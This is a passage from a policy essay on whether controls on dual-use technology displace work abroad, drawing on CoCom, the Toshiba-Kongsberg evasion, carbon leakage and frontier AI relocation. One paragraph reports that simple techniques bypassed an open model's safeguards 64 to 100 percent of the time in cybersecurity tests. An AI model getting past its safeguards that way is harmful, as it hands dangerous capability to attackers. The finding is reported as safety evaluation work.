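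Threats like this are hard to believe because they are easy to make. Leaving the EU would have benefited OpenAI only if complying cost more than the company could earn there, and in 2023 nobody knew what the Act would finally require. The threat may still have been worth making, because legislators had not finished the text. OpenAI also lobbied more quietly. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that the company had told EU officials the year before that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final Act gives general-purpose models a separate, mostly lighter set of duties. Other companies and some governments had wanted much the same, so OpenAI's influence on this outcome is uncertain.

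In March 2025 the company proposed an explicit trade to the White House, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Developers would work voluntarily with the federal government on security in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The House approved such relief that May by passing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

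Companies then put money into state elections. In February 2026 Meta launched a $65 million campaign to support candidates friendly to the AI industry through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. That month Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium, gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation. One company's lobbying can therefore partly offset another's. Unlike the other responses, lobbying aims to change the rule for every firm, including competitors.

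California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act survived these efforts, so OpenAI has received little of the relief it asked for in 2025. But it has since agreed to the federal review it had offered in exchange.

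## Why some controls displaced work and others did not

OpenAI accepted federal review although no law required it, while Chinese AI laboratories moved training runs to Malaysia. These cases show what firms can do but are too few to show how often a costly rule makes a firm move. Economists have far better data on environmental rules, which cover thousands of factories and differ from place to place.

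### How often environmental rules make firms move

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that strict pollution rules drive dirty industries to places with lax ones. One of the larger measured effects comes from American counties whose air fails the national ozone standard, where states must regulate polluters more strictly. *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, a recently updated IZA World of Labor review, reports that ozone-producing industries opened 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants in those counties. Firms responded mainly when choosing where to build next, and existing plants in those counties survived longer than elsewhere, probably because the strictest requirements fell on new plants and expansions.

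Firms may have built some of the missing plants elsewhere and others nowhere, so that figure is not a leakage rate. It also covers moves within one country, which are easier than moves abroad. In a comparison of European countries, lax rules significantly attracted production only in industrial chemicals, the dirtiest industry studied. The same review reports that American paper companies with poor compliance records avoided strict states more than companies with good records did, so the firms that leave may be the ones regulators most want to watch.

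International estimates of carbon leakage are mostly small. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing, puts the median leakage rate at about 3 percent and the average at 14 percent. A minority of cases with very high leakage, especially in small open economies and in basic metals, raise the average. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found that regulation affected trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, but that the effects were small compared with general trends in production. In slides from 2020, Dechezleprêtre attributed 1 to 3 percent of the change in manufacturing jobs, trade and investment over twenty years to stricter environmental policy.

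These numbers may understate the effect of a harsher rule. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, notes that carbon prices have mostly been low and that governments have protected exposed industries. Even so, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, reports that studies of actual outcomes found investment moving away from the European and Chinese carbon markets, though their findings on trade in goods were mixed.

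Industries also differ in how easily they can leave. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, contrast steel and cement, which depend on local infrastructure and customers, with more mobile manufacturing. Bitcoin mining is extremely mobile because it needs little more than computers, electricity and an internet connection. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies bans that would increase global emissions, a leakage rate above 100 percent. The way a typical factory responds to controls is therefore a poor guide to how an industry whose main equipment is computers would respond.

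### How CoCom worked

The longest test of dual-use controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the common rules through its own export licences.

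CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military potential. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three parts. Members agreed not to sell items in the first part without the committee's permission. They could sell limited quantities of items in the second, and had to watch how buyers used items in the third. The first part grew to 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

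A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which every member had to approve. In 1977 the committee considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also submitted nearly two-fifths of that year's requests, largely because American companies led the world in computers.

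The low rejection rate probably understates how much CoCom restricted trade, because governments presumably did not forward requests they expected to lose, and many firms would not have applied. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 report by an expert panel, argued that the unanimity rule let one country veto the removal of an outdated control, which the others might then enforce half-heartedly.

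A government could override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but this happened only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, governments did not submit awkward cases to CoCom at all. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes the case of the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because French firms were selling similar presses. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to the sales. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union got French presses instead.

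#### What it delayed

The National Academies panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" after the allies tightened it in the early 1980s. Computers give some idea of the delay in the Soviet bloc, where the Ryad machines, copies of the System/360 range that IBM announced in 1964, appeared in the early 1970s.

CoCom was only partly responsible for the technology gap between the Soviet Union and the West. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, concludes that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than either side had expected. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. A better-organised buyer would have got more from the technology that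 leaked through. Galeev and Sastry still conclude that CoCom worked, although they stress that firms often evaded it and governments rarely responded.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known evasion began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track its submarines by their propeller noise, and it wanted machines that could cut quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them.

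These machines could move in nine directions, or axes, at once, which let them shape the complicated curves of a propeller blade. CoCom banned machines with more than two axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its equipment was for a simpler machine. The machines actually went to a shipyard, where they arrived in 1983. The following year, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller propeller-milling machines for $10.7 million, describing them as drilling machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that the ministry approved this sale too without question.

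Most smugglers of the period sent goods through third countries, but these firms declared the true destination and lied about the product. A good engineer could have caught them by comparing the machine with the licence, but apparently nobody did.

Accounts differ on how the scheme came to light. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had asked for money to keep quiet, did not get it, and reported the sale to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned of it in the spring of 1987, and in May Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine.

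#### Penalties and reforms

By then the three-year limit on prosecution had passed for the machine sales, so prosecutors could charge the company only over parts and software it supplied later. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that in 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The fine was less than 0.1% of the $28 million the eight machines had sold for.

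Administrative penalties cost far more. The trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) values at over $100 million. The parent company, Toshiba, said it had known nothing, but its top two executives resigned. C. Itoh, the large trading house that had brokered the export, received a three-month ban on selling machine tools to the Soviet bloc. Wako Koeki received only a reprimand, even though The Christian Science Monitor reported that Wako had known about the deception and that C. Itoh apparently had not. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

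Suppose, generously, that the whole $28 million was profit and that the company expected to lose $100 million if caught. Cheating would then have been profitable as long as the chance of being caught was below 28 percent. If only a fifth of the price was profit, the chance had to be below 6 percent. Officials could check so little that a chance this low may have seemed realistic. Some Toshiba employees also said they believed other countries were breaking the rules.

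Members of Congress wanted to ban all Toshiba imports, but American companies that depended on Toshiba lobbied against the ban. Apple, for example, could get the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba. President Reagan argued that the real problem was weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). The final sanctions were narrower than Congress wanted. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred US agencies from buying from either parent company or the two subsidiaries for three years, but it banned imports only from the subsidiaries. Galeev and Sastry are therefore wrong to write that the White House banned all Toshiba imports.

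Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecution by the same amount, and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had six licensing officials, proposed hiring about three more and extending its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. The American law, published on GovInfo, also provides for sanctions of two to five years against foreign companies for future violations of this kind.

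### Comparing the cases

The table compares CoCom with the main cases from earlier sections. Its entries are rough judgments, and "yes" means the condition favoured the control.

| Case | Hard to move? | Few foreign suppliers? | Allies joined? | State's hold over the firm | Easy to detect? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime secrecy orders | No | Unclear | Partly | Contracts, for some firms | No | Firms without contracts patented less |
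| CoCom | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Licences at home | Partly | Delay, with leaks |
| Siberian pipeline | Yes | No | No | American parts and data | Yes | Compressors delivered |
| Encryption, 1990s | No | No | Partly | Limits on American help | Partly | Some development abroad; limits relaxed |
| Satellites after 1999 | Yes | No | No | American parts | No | Some sales lost, few factories moved |
| Chips sold to China | Partly | Yes | Partly | American technology | Partly | Redesign and some smuggling |
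| Chips rented abroad | No | Yes | No | None until November 2026 | Partly | Training moved abroad |
| Sale of Honor | No | Yes | No | None over the new owner | Yes | New owner could buy chips |
| Manus | No | No | No | Buyer's Chinese revenue | Yes | Company moved; sale undone |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Disputed | No | American headquarters | Yes | Firm obeyed and over-complied |

Ten cases are too few to calculate how much each of at least five conditions matters, so it is more useful to compare cases that differ in only one or two respects.

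Chinese laboratories' access to Nvidia's chips is a good test of the effect of mobility. Smuggling banned chips into China and renting the same chips in Malaysia involved the same government, buyers and product. Renting was easier, and lawful at the time, and it became a regular business. Producers can also lose customers without moving, as American satellite makers did. Saleem and Gozgor similarly argue that strict rules may increase steel imports without any steelworks moving.

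A seller's compliance has little effect when buyers can get the same thing from foreign suppliers, as they could with the French presses and, on a larger scale, with encryption. Yet advanced AI chips have few foreign substitutes, and firms still redesigned, rented and smuggled them. A lack of substitutes makes a control more worthwhile, but it also makes evasion more profitable, because buyers who cannot switch suppliers will pay more for any remaining way to get the restricted product.

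American controls were easier to enforce when allied governments accepted them. The United States aimed both CoCom's machine-tool rules and the 1982 pipeline ban at the Soviet Union. Japan and Norway had accepted the machine-tool rules, so when the Toshiba sale became public, they punished their own firms and tightened their laws. Britain and France rejected the pipeline ban, and France ordered its firm to deliver. Membership in CoCom did not ensure enforcement, however, since Japan was already a member when its officials approved the propeller machines. The National Academies panel considered goods passing through third countries the weakest part of the system. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the controlled products themselves, never joined.

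A state that lacks allies can try to extend its own rules abroad. Galeev and Sastry note that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control reexports. The National Academies panel thought these controls did little good inside the alliance. It reasoned that if a host government could not stop a bad sale, officials in Washington were unlikely to, and that the Soviet Union could also buy equally advanced equipment that contained nothing American. The Toshiba machines are an example of the second problem, because American reexport rules did not cover them.

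A state's controls work better abroad when the firm needs something from that state. Dresser (France) was under pressure from its own government to defy the demand, whereas Meta had Chinese revenue at stake and no government ordering it to resist. Companies that sell to their own government might obey more readily for similar reasons. Wartime contractors kept patenting under the secrecy orders, while other firms pulled back.

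Kongsberg is harder to explain. It belonged to the Norwegian state and was developing missiles for the US Navy, so it had a great deal to lose, but its trading arm still lied about the sale. The staff who arranged the sale probably did not expect to be caught, and most of the damage would have fallen on other parts of the company. Dependence on government business gives a firm a reason to obey only if the people making the decision expect the government to discover a violation.

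CoCom was weak at detecting violations. According to a memorandum released by the CIA, perhaps its greatest limitation was that it depended on exporters to report their own sales honestly. An activity is easier to detect if it needs rare materials or licensed customers, as private uranium enrichment did in the 1960s. But detection only deters firms that would have to break the law. Huawei's sale of Honor and Chinese laboratories' use of Malaysian data centres were both public knowledge, and both were lawful.

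How easily a firm can move its work and whether foreign suppliers are available seem to determine how it can avoid a control, while its dependence on the state and the risk of detection affect whether it does. Allies affect both, since they remove foreign suppliers and can investigate firms that the state imposing the control cannot reach. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that being able to move work easily does not mean a firm will. Software is among the easiest things to move, but Anthropic's headquarters, staff and largest market were in the United States, and it switched the models off within hours.

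### Why the record misleads

Historians know only about evasions that were discovered. If Wako Koeki's manager had received his money, the Toshiba sale might still be secret. A rise in known cases can result from more smuggling or better policing. If officials catch 5 of 100 illegal shipments one year and 10 of 100 the next, the number of known cases doubles even though the amount of smuggling is the same.

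Successful controls are also hard to see. A propeller machine in a Leningrad shipyard makes headlines, but a sale that a firm never attempted leaves no court record or angry customer. CoCom's statistics recorded requests, so they missed every sale that a firm gave up without making a request. Hidden evasion makes controls look more effective than they were, while unrecorded deterrence makes them look less effective, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

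Estimates of harm often come from people with a stake in them. Companies hurt by a rule tend to blame it for lost sales, as satellite makers did during a telecoms slump. Officials who want stricter rules have an incentive to overstate the harm from evasion. King's College London cites claims that the Toshiba sale did between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy, a range too wide to show how large the damage was. The Los Angeles Times reported that American authorities contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the Toshiba machines arrived.

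### Do such controls always fail?

A control on dual-use technology is futile only if buyers get a comparable capability about as soon, as cheaply and in similar quantities as they would have without it. Some critics argue that all such controls are futile because determined buyers always find a way. Their best case is encryption, since by 1999 foreigners could get strong products from many countries. But a list of leaks cannot establish the general claim, because it doesn't show what buyers would have obtained without the controls. Eight milling machines reached Leningrad, for example, but nobody knows how many more the Soviet Union would have bought on an open market.

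Critics who call the Toshiba sale a disaster have to concede that the ban was valuable while it held. One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller-making by seven to ten years. If so, the ban had been denying the Soviet Union years of progress until two companies broke it. If Soviet submarines were already quiet, the leak did little harm, but the ban had also achieved little on propellers.

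Defenders of a control have to show that it caused the gap between two countries' technology. The Soviet economy, for example, was wasteful and would have lagged anyway. Defenders also have to show that the time gained was worth the lost trade and the quarrels with allies, and say what the time was for. A few years' delay is a success if the state uses it to build defences or keep a military lead, and a failure if the aim was to keep the technology away for good.

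By that standard CoCom probably succeeded. Some controlled technology got through, but CoCom raised the price of Western technology and slowed its arrival for decades, and the Soviet Union ran a large intelligence effort to get around it. Galeev and Sastry warn against expecting as much from controls today. CoCom's members shared an enemy that sold little to the West, while China is a major trading partner that can retaliate by withholding rare earths. China can also recruit engineers who have worked for leading foreign chip companies, which the Soviet Union could rarely do.

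## Which parts of frontier AI agent development could move

CoCom controlled goods such as milling machines, which had to be shipped across borders. An AI agent depends on chips in data centres, model weights, staff, money, customers and a company's legal seat. Some of these can be moved to another country in an hour, but others are very hard to move.

Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. Building an agent on top of an existing model takes far less, because the builder only connects the model to tools and writes the software that guides it through a task. A small team can do this with rented access to another company's model, as the Chinese developers of Manus did before they moved the company to Singapore.

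| Input | Training a frontier model | Building agents on an existing model | Who could stop the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Slow to move, though new sites can open abroad | Easy, since rented chips are enough | The United States, cloud companies, chipmakers |
| Weights | Easy to copy, hard to use without chips | Open weights are available everywhere | The United States for closed weights, nobody for published ones |
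| Staff | Individuals can leave, whole teams less easily | Small teams move easily | Host countries' visa offices, and limits on technical help |
| Money | Hard to replace outside the United States | Little needed | The US Treasury, through sanctions |
| Customers | Easy to serve from abroad | Easy to serve from abroad | Any state that can close its own market |
| Legal seat | Easy on paper, with little effect | Easy | Officials who review foreign takeovers |

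### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same estimates that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

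That leaves roughly 18 percent of compute for all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The rest of the world would have about 3 million, spread over dozens of countries and already in use. A frontier laboratory that left the United States with its staff and software could not quickly rent enough compute to replace what it had left behind.

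Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A developer that wanted to move its computing would therefore need the cooperation of an American cloud company.

China offers no easy substitute for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

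### Weights

Weights are the easiest input to move. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes a Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Using the weights is harder, because a user would need about 38 H100 GPUs, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Renting that many is a modest expense for a company, but most individuals couldn't afford it.

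The United States has few rules on exporting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on one company's models by letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No state can recall weights that a developer has already published.

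### Staff, money and customers

The leading American laboratories rely heavily on staff from abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites counts by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. It puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent. Many of these people could go home or to a third country, and the United States does not stop researchers from leaving.

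A government can limit what researchers do after they leave. Trade-secret law forbids them from taking documents or code, and export rules can restrict technical help. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and several companies withdrew American staff within days. A similar rule against helping an AI laboratory in Paris or Toronto would be a much bigger step.

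Money is harder to replace. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. Private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the European Union, according to the news site The Recursive. A case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth, but Anthropic raises its money as an American company. Agent builders need much less money; Manus, for example, had a working product before its $75 million funding round.

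Customers don't have to move, because a developer can sell access over the internet from any country. But the United States is the largest market, and a company that left to escape American rules might still have to obey them to sell there.

### The legal seat and offers from Europe

A company can move its legal seat by paperwork. The medical-device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by merging with a smaller Irish company, but still ran its business from Minnesota. An AI laboratory that did the same would do little to escape American control, because export rules would still cover its chips, weights and engineers in the United States. If the merger gave foreigners control, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that reviews such deals, could recommend that the president block it.

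Two European politicians have nevertheless proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe. According to the German public broadcaster DW, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesperson for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission in March 2026. He suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a base and an alliance of European investors, including pension funds. The idea was his own, and the German government had made no offer.

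Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported on June 28 that Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, had asked the EU's technology commissioner in a letter to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He promised legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not say how the move would work. Anthropic did not immediately comment, and two days later the American government lifted the last of the restrictions that had prompted the letter.

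Neither letter offered computing power, which a frontier laboratory would find hardest to replace. The Recursive reports that American companies supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would probably still rent computing power from Amazon or Google, and Washington could put pressure on it through them.

### The argument that frontier companies cannot leave

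In February 2026 Anders Woodruff made the fullest case that relocation is not a real option, in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. By leaving, Woodruff means moving abroad to escape the American government's hold, which would require a company to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. His argument has four premises:

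1. A frontier company needs its American chips to stay competitive.
2. The president can block the export of those chips, and the company's dealings with foreigners, under existing law and without a vote in Congress.
3. A company could not leave secretly, because the move would involve hundreds or thousands of staff and millions of chips.
4. The government would want to stop it.

He concludes that frontier companies probably cannot leave even if they strongly want to, and that legislators should give little weight to threats to leave. He adds that blocking a departure would be much easier than nationalising a company, since a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

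#### Putting the new chips abroad

A company could leave its old chips where they are and install new ones abroad, whereas Woodruff describes a company that has to get its chips out. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a laboratory's own stock grew that fast and every new chip went abroad, 60 percent of its compute would be abroad after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 percent after two. If half the new chips went abroad, the shares would be 30 and 42 percent.

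Rapid growth also makes a cut-off more damaging. If the government stopped a laboratory from buying more chips while a rival of the same size kept growing its compute 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory would have 40 percent of its rival's compute after one year and 16 percent after two. The government could do this even to a company already settled abroad, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, depends on American equipment and software. Washington used that dependence against Huawei in 2020.

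So far American officials have encouraged data centres in friendly countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration backed plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI joined the first phase. The Diffusion Rule would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, but the rule lapsed. The November 2026 rule on remote access also favours American-owned buyers, so a company that stopped being American would need licences for later shipments to places such as Malaysia.

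Physical limits also slow the shift. The Carnegie study finds that how quickly a data centre can be connected to power matters more than energy costs or tax breaks. Grid capacity, permits and local opposition increasingly delay American projects, and Gulf states are advertising energy and capital to attract developers. Even so, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave about 69 percent in the United States, only slightly less than today.

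Woodruff admits that he found no good estimates of where each company's compute is. His first premise looks right for now. It will weaken for any laboratory that builds heavily in the Gulf or Asia, but that laboratory will still depend on Washington for new chips.

#### Smuggling

Woodruff argues that smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would have to move millions. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. Those chips came through many sellers over several years, and no single buyer received them all.

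The United States may also become better at finding chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which lets a regulator determine where a chip is. This should work best on a known company with a few large sites. But if a frontier laboratory's chips disappeared from a data centre in Texas, the landlord would notice long before a verification system detected it.

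#### What courts might allow

Woodruff relies on two laws. Under the export rules, moving controlled chips out of the country is an export even if the owner stays the same, and the government can add items and destinations to the controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Moving a company abroad would almost certainly involve such transactions, such as paying rent to a foreign landlord.

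In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA by holding that it does not authorise tariffs. Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the law was written to block transactions, and that seems right. A laboratory would have a better argument that IEEPA does not reach its weights, because the law exempts informational materials. That exemption is partly why federal judges blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok in 2020. Nobody has tested whether weights qualify, and the exemption does not cover some information that export law already controls.

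Woodruff also writes that moving intellectual property would be illegal. That is too strong a claim about model weights while no general rule covers them, although the government could restrict their transfer by letter. A company that challenged the government in court might also win too late. Dresser (France) got no quick relief from American judges, and a laboratory that lost its banks and chip suppliers for a year would fall far behind its competitors.

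#### Whether the government would act

Woodruff cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and similar language from the Biden administration. He expects an AI company's departure to cause the kind of uproar that would follow if the arms maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued four months after he wrote, supports his view, because officials who would cut off a company's foreign users over a reported weakness in its safeguards would be very unlikely to let the whole company leave.

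A counterexample is that the same administration lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Woodruff answers that Nvidia's profits stay in the United States, that selling chips makes other countries depend on American suppliers, and that officials can stop the sales later, whereas a company that has left is difficult to bring back.

A change of government would probably not help a departing company much, because politicians who want AI to grow would want to keep the company, and those who want to restrict AI would not want it to escape their rules. A new government is more likely to change what counts as leaving. An administration on good terms with the Gulf states or Britain might accept a second headquarters there, as long as American officials kept some say over the chips and weights. Woodruff thinks the government would resist even moves to allies, because an allied government could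 use the technology against American interests. He notes that Washington has threatened allies before to make them enforce chip controls.

#### Researchers who leave on their own

Woodruff accepts that individuals can emigrate with their own savings, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the companies they left. Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is a fair test. It became Europe's best-known model developer within a year but has not overtaken the American companies. A small group can take enough knowledge with it to build good models, but then faces the same shortage of money and chips as everyone else outside the United States and China.

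These tests support Woodruff on the sudden departure of a whole company, but less so on a slow shift of data centres and staff. Such a shift could give foreign governments more and more influence over American laboratories without any company announcing that it was leaving. His argument also covers only companies, and the work itself can move abroad if foreign rivals take it over, even if every American company stays.

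### How far behind the rivals are

Developers outside American control already publish strong models, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how soon others could replace a restricted American one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open model, it finds the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models on cybersecurity. Epoch AI has measured the gap in both general capability (Epoch AI, May 2026) and cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

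| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The gap shrinks whenever someone publishes a better open model and then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later. Some of the differences in the table are therefore due to when each gap was measured.

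The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Training on material that resembles the public tests may have raised some open models' scores. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

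Governments worry most about cybersecurity, where advanced capabilities have spread quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field.

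Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concluded in June that such advances made the debate over controlling Mythos moot. That goes too far if defenders can use five months to repair their software. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, says that closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks while open models keep catching up. Controls on American models could therefore still deny foreigners the newest abilities for a few months at a time.

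These gaps show roughly how soon rivals would match the last American model if American laboratories stopped, but not how fast those rivals would go beyond it. Chinese laboratories train partly on the answers of American models and have about a tenth of the world's compute, so their progress might slow once they caught up.

### Falling training costs

Rivals can catch up partly because matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, whereas Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, roughly one eight-thousandth of the world's present AI compute, so many countries could host a run of that size. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of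 frontier models within a year.

Stanford HAI gives a similar example. OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because parameter count mainly determines what a model costs to run and the comparison covers only some benchmarks.

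Staying at the frontier has become more expensive. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Growth may have slowed since the paper appeared, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the old trend held, a laboratory would need about 17 times as much training compute in two years to stay at the frontier, but less than it needs now to reach today's level.

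If a state restricted only the leading laboratories, the work could move to other developers in the same country. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. Cloud companies could rent smaller developers any capacity that the laboratories gave up, and a narrow rule might not cover those developers.

### Customers who switch

Customers can move faster than laboratories. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who shop around, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

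They also link several foreign releases to the American order of June 12. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a leading Japanese laboratory promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. No company can train a model in a day, so the order could only have affected the timing and advertising of these releases. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have had other causes, such as price.

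Agent builders can already switch models cheaply. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and $10 per million it writes. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 for a task would cost its owner $3. OpenAI charges the same rates for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. A builder who also wanted to avoid depending on Moonshot could download the weights and run them on rented chips.

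## What firms would probably do if AI agents were controlled

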